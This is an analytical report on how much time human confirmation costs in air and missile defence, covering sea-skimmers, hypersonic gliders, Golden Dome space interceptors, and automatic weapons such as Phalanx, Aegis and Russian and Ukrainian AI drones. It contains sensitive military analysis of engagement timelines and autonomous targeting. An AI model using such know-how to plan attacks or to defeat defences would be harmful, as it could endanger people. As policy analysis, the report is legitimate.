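The two slower cases are realistic. Many anti-ship cruise missiles fly just below the speed of sound, as the one that USS *Gravely* shot down probably did, and others, such as China's YJ-12, are supersonic. The 1.7 km/s case, which is Mach 5 at sea level, is only an illustration. According to *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023), a typical glider flies at Mach 5 at a height of 28 km. Air at sea level is about 50 times as dense. Even missiles with engines stay high. China's Xingkong-2 hypersonic cruise missile reportedly flew at 29 to 30 km in its first test, and Wright and Tracy calculate that an engine able to hold such speeds in a dive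 through dense air would be impractically large.

A hypersonic glider, which a rocket accelerates and which then glides unpowered to its target, flies much higher than a sea-skimming missile, so it comes into view much further away. At an altitude of 30 km, it clears the horizon of a ship's radar at about 730 km. At 2 km/s, that leaves at most about six minutes, because the radar may not be powerful enough to detect the glider as soon as it clears the horizon. Wright and Tracy expect detection at about 400 km or more, and the glider covers 400 km in 200 seconds. Although it flies more than seven times as fast as a subsonic sea-skimmer, its height gives a crew relying on the ship's radar nearly twice as much warning.

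### What remains for a person

Not all of the warning time is available for a decision. Suppose that the radar detects the missile at range R, the missile flies at speed v, and an interceptor with average speed u has to meet it at range r. If the computers need a time t_machine to form the track and work out a firing solution, the time left for a person is

$$t_{person} = \frac{R - r}{v} - \frac{r}{u} - t_{machine}$$

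The first term is how long the missile takes to fly to the meeting point, and the second is how long the interceptor takes to get there.

The calculation for sea-skimmers assumes that the last useful intercept is 5 km from the ship, that the interceptor averages 1 km/s and that the computers need 8 seconds. The calculation for gliders assumes an intercept 30 km out by a Patriot PAC-3 MSE, a ground-based interceptor whose speed Wright and Tracy estimate at 1.8 km/s. It allows 40 seconds for the computers because a long-range radar may update only every ten seconds and the software needs several updates. These are round numbers for illustration.

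| Attacker | Detected at | Time to impact | Left for a person | Cost of a five-second confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimmer, 0.27 km/s | 31 km | 115 s | 83 s | About 1 km of intercept distance |
| Sea-skimmer, 0.9 km/s | 31 km | 35 s | 16 s | The chance of a second shot |
| Sea-skimmer, 1.7 km/s (illustration) | 31 km | 18 s | 2 s | The only shot |
| Glider, 2 km/s (best case) | 730 km | 365 s | 293 s | Nothing |
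| Glider, 2 km/s | 400 km | 200 s | 128 s | Nothing |
| Glider, 3 km/s | 400 km | 133 s | 66 s | Nothing |

Some people have proposed a minimum of five seconds for human confirmation. Waiting that long does not reduce the chance of intercepting the gliders, because they are still out of the interceptor's reach while the person decides.

A ship has time for human confirmation against the supersonic sea-skimmer, but the delay removes its chance to fire a second interceptor if the first misses. If the computer fires at once, the first interceptor meets the missile about 12.5 km out. The ship takes two seconds to see whether it hit and, if it missed, can launch a second, which meets the missile at 5.6 km. If a person first takes five seconds to confirm, the first intercept happens at about 10 km and the second would happen at 4.4 km, which is too close. Suppose each interceptor has an independent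 70% chance of success. The missile then gets through 9% of the time with two shots and 30% of the time with one. The ship could confirm and still keep the figure at 9% by launching two interceptors together, but it would then use two every time instead of an average of 1.3.

Late detection is a bigger problem than human confirmation. If waves and bad weather hide the supersonic missile until it is 20 km away, the time left for a person to decide falls from 16 seconds to about 4. Even a slow missile leaves no time for confirmation if the crew notices it only in the last few kilometres.

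### What is new about hypersonic missiles

Long-range ballistic missiles have carried warheads at hypersonic speeds for decades. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, compared a glider with a ballistic warhead of the same mass on the same booster rocket. They based the glider on the HTV-2, an American experimental vehicle, using aerodynamic data from flight tests. The ballistic warhead could take its usual high arc, which rises more than 1,000 km above the Earth, or a flatter path. Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived later than the warhead on the flatter path and only modestly earlier than the one on the high arc. Drag slows the glider more because a ballistic warhead spends most of its flight in space. A glider that starts its glide at 6 km/s loses half its speed over the next 6,000 km.

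These calculations are for one design, but they cast doubt on the claim that hypersonic missiles have suddenly made attacks between continents too fast for human decisions. If a glider's flight time is too short for a person to decide, then ballistic missiles on flat paths have long been too fast as well.

The low flight path is a bigger change. A ground radar can have a line of sight to a ballistic warhead 1,000 km up from more than 3,000 km away, but to a glider from only several hundred kilometres. The glider also flies too low for several kinds of interceptor. According to Wright and Tracy, the American GMD and SM-3 systems, which hit warheads in space, cannot engage anything below about 100 km. THAAD, which works at the upper edge of the atmosphere, cannot engage below 40 km. A glider at Mach 5 to Mach 10 flies at 28 to 38 km. That leaves interceptors like the Patriot's, which protect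 an area only a few tens of kilometres in radius and have to fire near the end of the flight. The glider may take as long to arrive as a ballistic missile, but the defender loses the early chances to shoot at it.

Once a ballistic missile's engines have stopped, a computer can work out roughly where the warhead will land, but a hypersonic glider can turn, which makes its target harder to predict. A commander may therefore know for several minutes that a hostile glider is coming without knowing which battery will have to fire. Removing the human does not solve this, because a computer would have the same difficulty predicting the target. This difficulty is a reason to divide the decision, so that a person confirms early that the track is hostile and a computer later picks the battery and the moment to fire.

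### Tracking and hitting a glider

Satellites can extend the warning because they detect the heat of a launch and of the glider itself. Tracy and Wright calculated that older American warning satellites could detect a glider that starts at 6 km/s for the first 19 minutes of its glide, about three-quarters of its maximum range. A newer type could follow it for almost the whole glide. If the glider turned only after it had become too cool to detect, it could fly at most about 400 km further and 200 km to the side. Slower gliders are cooler, and in the same model the older satellites can detect them only above 3.5 km/s and the newer ones only above 1.6 km/s.

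Osborn (2026), in *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, is more pessimistic about radar. He argues that gliders pass from one radar's field of view to the next too quickly for a continuous track, and that defenders need satellites in low orbits. That may be right for following a glider along its whole route, but it matters less to a single battery near the target, which needs a track only for the last few hundred kilometres. Osborn cites a Pentagon estimate that China's DF-17 glider can travel as far as 2,000 km. At an average of 2 km/s, that flight takes about 17 minutes, while a radar near the target can provide only three to six minutes of warning. Good satellite tracking would give people much of the remaining time to decide.

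China is also working on gliders that dodge interceptors. Osborn describes a 2022 paper from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics that proposes steering a glider with a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning). The network would react to approaching interceptors in flight, whereas gliders now mostly follow manoeuvres programmed before launch. Osborn doubts that China has put this into a working weapon. If China did, defenders would need better interceptors, or more of them. Dodging would take little time away from deciding whether the glider is hostile, because it would start only after someone had fired at the glider. Turning also reduces the glider's speed and range.

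Hitting a glider may be impossible however fast the decision is. Wright and Tracy start from the rule that an interceptor must be able to accelerate sideways two to three times as hard as its target. A body's sideways acceleration at a given air density grows with the square of its speed. When they put in estimated masses and lift for a Patriot interceptor and a glider, the rule reduced to

$$V_{interceptor} \gtrsim V_{target}$$

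so the interceptor has to be at least about as fast as the glider during the final dive. The Patriot PAC-3 MSE, at about Mach 6, should cope with gliders that start their dive at up to roughly Mach 10, since these slow down on the way. The US Navy's SM-2 and SM-6, at about Mach 4, may be too slow. Against a glider that is too fast for the available interceptors, letting the computer fire five seconds earlier gains nothing.

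The United States is developing a Glide Phase Interceptor to hit gliders before they dive. Airforce Technology's *Northrop Grumman receives $475m contract to accelerate GPI programme* reported that an extra $475.3 million had raised the programme's value to just over $1.3 billion, with a preliminary design review due by 2028. Production comes well after that review, so the weapon is years from service. Intercepting gliders earlier would also leave less time for a decision if radar had to do all the tracking. Suppose an interceptor averaging 3 km/s has to meet a 2 km/s glider 300 km out. Even if the radar detects the glider at 730 km, the interceptor's 100-second flight and 40 seconds of computing leave a person 75 seconds to decide, compared with 293 for the Patriot. If satellites track the glider from 1,500 km, the person has more than seven minutes.

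### Many attackers at once

A saturation attack also limits confirmation, because the operator must divide the available time among many targets. One operator who takes five seconds per target can confirm 16 subsonic sea-skimmers in the 83 seconds available, but only three supersonic ones in 16 seconds. If ten supersonic missiles came over the horizon together, the operator would not have time to approve interceptors for seven of them.

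With drones, the outcome depends mostly on when the defenders detect them. A drone flying at 50 metres a second and a height of 100 metres comes over the horizon of a 20-metre-high antenna about 60 km away and takes 20 minutes to arrive. In that time one operator could individually confirm more than 200 drones. But small drones are hard to detect. If the radar picks them up only at 5 km and the last useful shot is at 1 km, the operator has 80 seconds, enough to confirm 16. Gainey's prediction about swarms is therefore most worrying where drones are numerous and hard to detect.

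Removing the operator helps only if the operator slows the defence down. If a gun takes five seconds to destroy each drone, it can destroy no more than 16 in those 80 seconds with or without confirmation, because the operator can approve the next target while the gun is firing at the current one. An automatic system has an advantage when many weapons can fire at the same time. Adding operators and giving each one a sector could narrow that advantage.

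An operator can also approve a group of targets at once. Under the US definitions, someone who approves a flight of forty drones with one command has still selected the targets. But the operator scrutinises each track less, and may approve a light aircraft flying near the drones along with them. Software can reduce this danger by listing the approved tracks and excluding any that join later, so that the permission covers only objects that have at least appeared on the operator's screen. However, operators under pressure may not check the list.

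### Interceptors in orbit

Human confirmation is hardest to fit in when the aim is to hit a missile just after launch. President Trump's January 2025 order for Golden Dome, a national missile defence, calls for interceptors in space that can hit missiles during the boost phase, while their engines are still burning (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*). *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) puts this phase at about three minutes for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), followed by 20 to 30 minutes coasting through space and about 30 seconds of final descent. The boost phase is an attractive time to strike because the missile has not yet released its warhead or any decoys.

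According to *The "Golden Dome"*, an abstract in the American Physical Society's (APS) meeting archive, even an automatic system probably could not fire until 45 seconds after a solid-fuel rocket ignites. It would usually need another 30 seconds or more to determine whether the rocket is an ICBM on an attack trajectory. In a technical supplement to its missile-defence study, APS (2025) modelled North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 with a burn time of 170 seconds and its liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 with a burn time of 289 seconds. If detection and assessment take 75 seconds, an interceptor has at most 95 seconds to reach the solid-fuel missile before its engines burn out.

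Every second of deliberation shortens an interceptor's flight and so reduces the area it can cover. According to the abstract, a system that allows 30 seconds for assessment would need 4,000 interceptors in orbit to defend the continental United States against one solid-fuel ICBM, and 40,000 against a salvo of ten. The area an interceptor can reach grows roughly with the square of its flight time. A human confirmation that took five seconds, cutting the flight from 95 to 90 seconds, would therefore multiply the number needed against one missile by (95/90)², adding about 11%, or some 450 interceptors. A 30-second confirmation would more than double the total, to about 8,500. The true increases are probably larger, because this calculation ignores the time an interceptor needs to accelerate.

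More money can therefore pay for time for human confirmation in the boost phase, until the attacker builds faster-burning rockets. If the engines burned for 120 seconds instead of 170, the interceptor would have 45 seconds to fly even with no extra time for a person, and the same scaling would raise the number of interceptors about four and a half times. The totals are uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that stopping ten ICBMs would take 7,800 satellites, at $720 billion over two decades, according to DefenseScoop (2026). SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that the estimate uses a boost phase of three to five minutes, and the longer burn probably explains part of the gap with the 40,000.

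Accuracy is also a problem. Hundreds of rockets carrying satellites lift off in a typical year, and they have a boost phase too, while no country has ever attacked another with a nuclear-armed ICBM. Outside a crisis, almost every alarm would be false unless the software could recognise harmless launches extremely reliably. Prior notice of launches would help, and so would limiting the permission to fire to launches from one country during a few days of high alert. In both cases people would use their judgement before the rocket leaves the ground, since the 30 seconds afterwards are too short to brief a president.

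Designers could also put an officer "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". The system would launch an interceptor automatically, and the officer could call it off during its flight of up to 95 seconds. A false alarm would still waste an interceptor and might worry a rival, but it would destroy a harmless rocket only if the officer failed to act or the link broke.

No space-based interceptors are in service, and no public plan shows at what point a human would be involved. Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, quotes the analyst Todd Harrison as saying "There is no architecture", meaning none that the Pentagon has published. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, gave an outline in September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), existing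 systems are to provide a first stage by 2028, and new technologies a second by 2035. Twelve contractors for the interceptors have passed ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027.

The Space Force has promised to show an initial capability in 2028, according to *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome*. But ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* puts the final test, in which an interceptor has to destroy a missile in flight, a year later, in 2029, with procurement possible from 2030. Guetlein told Congress in April 2026 that he would not produce boost-phase interceptors in space if they proved unaffordable.

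Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. In November 2026 the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing on money already committed from the 2026 budget (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). Waterman reported doubts that the programme will survive a change of president (*Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, 2026). Such unsettled plans are weak evidence that armed forces must give up human confirmation now.

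### When to confirm, and how to gain time

A gun that destroys a supersonic missile a mile from the ship fires less than two seconds before impact. Nobody can judge a target in that time, so a person cannot confirm the shot at the moment of firing. But if radar detects the missile at the horizon, an operator has time to approve the track before the missile comes within the gun's range. The gun can then time its shots automatically and still count as semi-autonomous. The ship depends on permission given before any target appeared only when the missile is detected late, or when there are too many missiles to approve even in groups. US policy allows for this by exempting some operator-supervised defences against time-critical and saturation attacks from senior-level review.

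Permission to fire automatically can be narrow in such cases. Although Chierici argues strongly from speed, he would still have a person confirm each identification except in "extreme point-defence scenarios". He also observes that a missile at more than Mach 5 produces data very different from an airliner's, which supports limiting automatic fire to objects faster than any airliner. A minimum speed would not protect against a false track created by a sensor fault, but waiting for a few more matching radar updates would reduce that danger. With a radar that updates once a second, three more updates take three seconds. The supersonic sea-skimmer in the table leaves enough time for this, but the hypothetical one at Mach 5 does not.

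Earlier warning would leave time for human confirmation in most of the remaining cases. By the same horizon formula, a radar aircraft at 9,000 metres has a line of sight to a sea-skimmer at 10 metres from about 400 km away. If its radar can distinguish a supersonic missile from the waves at that distance, a person has about seven minutes to decide instead of 16 seconds. The ship has to receive the aircraft's track, and the aircraft has to be in the air when the attack comes, which an enemy will try to prevent. A captain who has no such aircraft and is within range of supersonic sea-skimmers has a good reason to switch to automatic. That reason is much weaker if the captain faces only gliders or a few subsonic missiles and the ship's own radar detects them in time.

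## Systems in service that can fire without confirmation

Armed forces have had weapons with an automatic setting for more than forty years. ARI names four kinds that can choose and attack targets under set conditions: the Phalanx gun, the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system and drones of the Harpy type. Reports from the war in Ukraine describe cheap drones that do something similar. Nearly all public information about these weapons comes from the governments that use them, the companies that sell them or enemies who have examined the wreckage, all of whom have reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.

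### Defences with a crew at hand

| Defence | What makes it fire in its automatic setting | What the crew can stop | What limits the harm | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | A fast object closing on the ship | An attack under way, by manual override | A range of about a mile | The US Navy, a maker and researchers |
| Aegis | A track that meets conditions the crew entered | A launch, or all firing | The conditions and the crew, since the missiles fly far | A researcher |
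| Patriot | A track that the software classes as an attacking missile | A launch, within the veto window | The crew, and a setting meant for missiles | A policy group and researchers |
| Iron Dome | A rocket heading for a protected area | Unclear from public accounts | Targets with nobody on board | The maker and the Israeli military |
| Active protection on vehicles | A rocket or missile about to hit | The setting, but not a single shot | A range of metres | A researcher |

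Phalanx is the best documented of these systems. The U.S. Navy describes it as the only close-in weapon in service that can carry out every step of an engagement by itself. The manufacturer General Dynamics (2017) makes the same claim in almost the same words, so the two statements probably come from one source and do not confirm each other. A 1991 accident, in which the Phalanx on USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of chaff, is better evidence that the automatic mode needs no human order, because nobody had a reason to publicise it.

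According to the Federation of American Scientists, the gun engages missiles and fast, low-flying aircraft without help from the ship's other systems. This last defence can therefore keep working if a hit has knocked out the main computer. However, a gun working alone relies only on its own measurements. The Navy says the crew can connect it to the ship's combat system, but unless they do, a friendly aircraft's reply to an identification challenge does not affect whether the gun fires.

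In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the Navy, Kunstmann (2025) explains that the guns exist to respond faster than people can. That is a good reason to fire automatically at a missile seconds from the hull. But the current version of Phalanx, Block 1B, also has a camera system for use against small fast boats, helicopters and drones. Civilians use boats and helicopters too, and a lookout can often watch one for minutes before it is close enough to do damage. The Navy's claim of automatic engagement refers to missiles and high-speed aircraft, and the need for speed does not justify automatic fire against much else.

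Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the US directive on autonomous weapons, describes its four settings in his book *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, a person directs each engagement. In semi-auto, the computer works out how to hit the track and the operator decides whether to fire. In auto SM, the computer carries out more of the steps, but a person still has to act before a missile leaves the ship. Auto-special is the only setting in which the ship fires at any track that meets the conditions unless a person intervenes.

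Two of the three settings with "auto" in their names therefore keep a human in the loop, so a report that a ship was "in auto" does not necessarily mean it could fire by itself. The presence of Aegis does not prove this either. USS *Vincennes* had Aegis when its crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but a person gave the order to fire.

Phalanx's short range limits the harm it can do, but Aegis missiles can reach aircraft many tens of kilometres away. Safety in auto-special depends on how narrowly the crew has written the conditions for firing and on whether anyone notices a mistake in time. The longer range does give the crew more time to veto fire on some targets, because they can watch a high-flying target for minutes before the ship needs to fire.

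Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system launches unless an operator vetoes it in time. Armies intend the automatic mode mainly for use against incoming missiles, which leave less time to respond than aircraft and have nobody on board. This restriction depends on the software correctly identifying what it tracks, which it failed to do in Iraq in 2003.

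Israel's Iron Dome shoots down short-range rockets. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. This avoids having to guess intent, the weakest step in threat evaluation, because a rocket falling on a town does harm whatever the people who fired it intended. Public accounts differ on whether a soldier has to approve each interceptor, and Israel does not publish the settings. The system can still fire by mistake, as it did in March 2018, when it launched interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza. The Israeli military blamed a detection system that was too sensitive. The mistake wasted expensive missiles, but a similar one in a system set to fire at manned aircraft could have killed a crew.

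Active protection systems, such as Israel's Trophy, defend tanks and other armoured vehicles. Small radars detect an incoming rocket or missile, and the system fires at it just before it hits. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre says that these systems, like ship defences, have modes that a person switches on, supervises and can switch off. But a rocket-propelled grenade flying at 300 metres a second from 150 metres away arrives in half a second, which leaves no time for anyone to veto the system's shot. So supervision means switching the system off when friendly soldiers gather around the vehicle, since they are the people its blast is most likely to hurt.

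How much a crew's presence protects people varies widely between systems. On an armoured vehicle, the crew's presence does nothing during the engagement, but the harm stays small because the system fires only at objects a few metres away that are about to hit the vehicle. With Aegis, the crew matters a great deal because little else would stop the system from firing at an airliner if a threshold were wrong.

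### Weapons sent out to search

Scharre disputes the claim that Aegis shows armed forces already use robots that hunt for targets on their own. He says the comparison would be fair only if a navy set the ship to auto-special, pointed it towards enemy territory and took everyone off, and that the risk of doing so is "vastly different".

The Israeli Harpy, an older weapon, resembles his abandoned ship but has a much smaller warhead and attacks under much narrower conditions. It flies to an area chosen before launch and circles there while its receiver searches for radar signals. When it finds a signal that matches one stored in its memory, it dives at the transmitter and explodes, without anyone on the ground approving the attack on that particular radar.

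Three things limit the danger Harpy poses. Few harmless objects emit a signal like that of a military air-defence radar, the warhead is small, and each drone can attack only once. But the drone detects only radio waves, so it cannot tell whether a radar is next to a hospital or in an empty field. The people who launch it have to know in advance what is likely to be near any radar in the area. This gets harder the longer the drone circles, because mobile radars may have changed position.

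Also, only approaching objects can trigger the weapons that defend a ship or tank, and most people have no reason to approach a warship at high speed. A drone that searches for targets, however, goes to places where other people already are.

### One approved target or a whole area

Many drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link, and each side jams the other's. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that a typical strike with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. If jamming cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, their work is wasted. Designers have therefore added software that can finish the attack by itself.

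In 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a Ukrainian news report, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment said his unit's software locks on to a target, follows it and steers the drone over the last metres. He said the software does not choose the target, and that his unit does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator.

To a bystander, a drone that follows one approved truck after its link drops looks the same as one that searches for any truck. The difference is in how many chances each has to make a mistake. Suppose that a searching drone examines a strip of ground of width *w* at speed *v* for a time *t*, that there are ρ harmless vehicles per square kilometre, and that the software mistakes each of them for a target with probability *f*. If the enemy has already left, the chance that the drone attacks something harmless is

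$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^{\,w v t \rho}$$

The more harmless vehicles a drone examines, the more likely it is to attack one. A drone that searches a strip 500 metres wide at 20 metres a second covers 6 square kilometres in ten minutes. If there are five harmless vehicles per square kilometre, it examines 30 of them. If the software mistakes 1% of harmless vehicles for targets, and its errors are independent, the chance that the drone attacks one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. In a half-hour search it would examine 90, and the chance would be about 60%.

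Suppose that a pilot looks at one truck through the drone's camera, approves it as the target from 300 metres away, and then loses the link. The drone arrives 15 seconds later. The software only has to keep following the object that the pilot picked, without recognising it as a military truck. It may switch by mistake to a similar truck parked alongside, or someone may run up to the truck in those 15 seconds. Vehicles elsewhere in the district do not add to these dangers.

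The two drones also differ in how recent the human judgement is. The pilot saw the truck 15 seconds before impact. The commander who sent the searching drone judged the whole area before launch, perhaps from photographs taken that morning, and cannot learn that a column of refugees has since entered it. Under the US definitions, the first drone is semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target, and the second is an autonomous weapon system.

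As with the Altius drone, a change of policy or software could allow drones with last-metre guidance to attack without human confirmation. The jamming that makes this guidance attractive also gives units a reason to use drones that never need a link, since jamming the link would not stop them.

### Russian drones without a radio link

Russia's V2U is a small attack drone with an onboard computer for recognising objects. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, Russia has used it in combat since February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart that June and found a Jetson Orin, part of a range of small Nvidia computers that starts at $249. US export controls cover the large chips in data centres but not these modules. Ukrainian investigators have linked the same computer to four families of Russian weapons.

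The computer alone is weak evidence that the V2U can attack without human confirmation. It could instead help the drone to navigate by landmarks when satellite signals fail, or to follow a target that a pilot has picked. Students and start-ups buy the same part for robots. The main accounts of how the V2U uses it also come from Ukraine, which has good access to the wreckage but is at war with the country that makes the drone.

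Better evidence comes from the attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Russian Molniya drone missed and killed three civilians. The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the drone's guidance as an experimental AI system. The drone flew in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio traffic from any of them. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drones had no antennas for remote control. The builders had not encrypted the drone's computer, so investigators could examine its terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack.

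A drone with no antenna and no radio traffic has no pilot, and the list of object types suggests that the software was meant to select a target at the end of the flight. On 6 July the drone hit the wall of an apartment building before it reached the station, so the claim that it selected the propane tanks is an inference from the code.

Whether this was autonomous targeting is also debatable. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Vadim Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a tool that people had programmed in advance and trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects, according to Interia's Polish report *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie?*. Both descriptions can be true, because people authorise a weapon to fire without confirmation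 by programming it in advance.

It is harder to say what the target was. If it was the petrol station, people chose it, and the software chose only where on it to aim, as many homing missiles do. If it was a propane tank, the software chose it. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) takes the second view and treats the strike as a move from human-directed flight to a machine's selection of the object. But because a petrol station is small, the people who launched this drone knew roughly what it would attack. They could not have known that if they had told it to search several square kilometres.

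The public learned of the drone's guidance seven weeks after the strike, and only because its computer survived in readable form. An autonomous attack looks like a piloted one from the street, so earlier cases may have gone unrecognised, and the first documented case may not have been the first. In response to the finding, defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks, hoping the software will not recognise the tanks.

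A July 2026 CSIS paper, with Bondar as lead author, is inconsistent about how far Russia has gone. It says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning full autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The definition of full autonomy can partly reconcile the two statements. For CSIS, it means that a drone takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies the target and decides how to strike it. Under the US directive, a weapon need only select and engage targets without further intervention to count as autonomous, a lower standard that Harpy met in the 1990s.

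This does not fully resolve the contradiction, because the paper calls the V2U "fully autonomous" in the same passage that denies anyone has fielded full autonomy. The later statement is also part of an argument that the United States must start experimenting at once, and a stronger claim about Russia helps that argument. The wreckage supports the narrower conclusion that Russia has used drones in combat that can choose an object to attack near a place people picked, and that it was still testing them in the summer of 2026.

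### The Ukrainian "Terminator" test

Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, says that ten drones chose their own targets in an attack near Bakhmut. The drones flew in a "Terminator mode", with no link to an operator and no video sent back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). This would be a clear case of drones searching an area without an approved target.

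The test took place around the middle of 2024. New Scientist published the claim on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), and commentators took it up in August. Kyiv has not confirmed it, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) pointed out on 17 August.

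The evidence is thin. Nobody has published footage of the attack. Pilots flew ordinary drones over the area afterwards and, by Kokhanovskyy's account, found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Something else could have killed the soldiers, since the front line was full of artillery and piloted drones. Even if the autonomous drones did hit those targets, that accounts for only about three of the ten. The other seven may have crashed, found nothing or hit things that the pilots did not notice. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, and he told the story at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. But he was admitting to something that his government's rules forbid, which makes it less likely that he invented the story.

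A second statement gives the claim some support. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that in recent months Kyiv had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He was in a position to know, but he no longer spoke for the government, and a test against those targets in 2026 does not confirm that drones killed soldiers in 2024.

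Even if the account is accurate, the test may not have been the first of its kind. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The panel said the drones could attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone that way.

### What Ukraine's rules allow

Ukraine's official position is that it doesn't field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that the Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on autonomous weapons. The ministry's prohibition is therefore a working rule,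 and no public document sets out its scope, its exceptions or what happens to a unit that breaks it.

Small Wars Journal instead describes the rule as a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, this would forbid the last-metre guidance that the Ukrainian major openly described. A rule that a person must verify the target is more consistent with what units say they do, since a pilot can approve a truck as the target and leave the steering to software.

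In a submission to the United Nations on military AI, Ukraine listed the emergence of fully autonomous weapon systems among the risks of an arms race, but did not promise to do without them. It also warned that poor target identification could kill more civilians.

The most detailed text is a set of guidelines for the Ukrainian armed forces, *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), published by Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation that teaches armed forces and armed groups the laws of war. Its *Resources* page lists the booklet as training material. The guidelines recommend that people keep control over the choice of target and the moment of attack. They advise against using autonomous systems in densely populated areas except for imperative military necessity, such as defence against attacks. Under the guidelines, an autonomous system that loses its link should return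 to base, shut down or make itself harmless.

Under these guidelines, a drone could finish an attack on a truck that its pilot had approved as a target, because the guidelines count a system as autonomous only if it selects targets by itself. As Kokhanovskyy describes it, the "Terminator" test went against the guidelines on human control and lost links, because the drones chose what to attack and deliberately flew without a link. But the guidelines are recommendations, so a commander who ignores them has not disobeyed an order.

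The rules may also be loosening. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing more flexible rules with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware. In an undated report by Cyber Daily, a Ukrainian official argued that adding more drones no longer solves the problem and called for autonomous systems that identify targets and manoeuvre by themselves. He said Ukraine already had some.

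Removing human confirmation would be easiest to justify in defence against Russian drones. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step, and he would like to remove that step too. In 2025 the government's fundraising platform promoted Sky Sentinel, a machine-gun turret whose backers say it can find, track and shoot at attack drones with very little human involvement. Both claims come from people with an interest in selling the systems.

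The case for letting these weapons fire by themselves is that a wrong engagement usually does much less harm than a missed one, so the firing threshold should be low. No airliners have flown over Ukraine since February 2022, and most attack drones have nobody on board. Friendly drones are common, since CSIS estimates that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, but shooting one down usually wastes only some money and a mission. Missing an attack drone may kill people in an apartment block. However, Ukrainian crewed aircraft also fly in this airspace, and a turret that fires bullets at a low angle over a city can kill people far behind its target. It is strange that Ukraine requires human confirmation for interceptors, where it protects the fewest people, while a former minister talks about fully autonomous strikes in Crimea.

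### Why success rates do not give error rates

Accounts of weapons in service can show that an automatic mode exists and that armed forces use it, and for Phalanx they show both beyond reasonable doubt. They provide much less evidence about error rates, because nearly all the published figures are counts of successes.

UNITED24 Media credits Ukraine's AI-assisted interceptor drones with success rates "as high as 95%" and with nearly 30% of aerial kills. The first figure is a best case, and it is unclear whether it is a share of all launches or only of interceptors that found their target. Neither figure measures how often the drones hit friendly aircraft.

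Grosswald's *Britain Gains Access to Ukraine's Battlefield-AI Corpus* reports a similar figure from Ukraine's defence ministry, which says its software analyses more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and identifies about 70% of enemy targets. No outsider has audited this claim. A 70% rate means that the software misses about three targets in ten, but it doesn't show how often the software labels a tractor as a tank. An average of one false identification per feed would add up to more than 100,000 a month without changing the 70%. People now review what the software finds, but the number of false identifications would matter more than the number of correct ones in any decision to let it trigger a weapon.

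Known accidents are not enough to calculate an error rate, because navies rarely publish how many hours their guns spend in automatic mode. They also rarely publish near misses, such as a gun that began to track a friendly helicopter before a sailor stopped it, although near misses would be the best measure of how much the crew contributes to safety.

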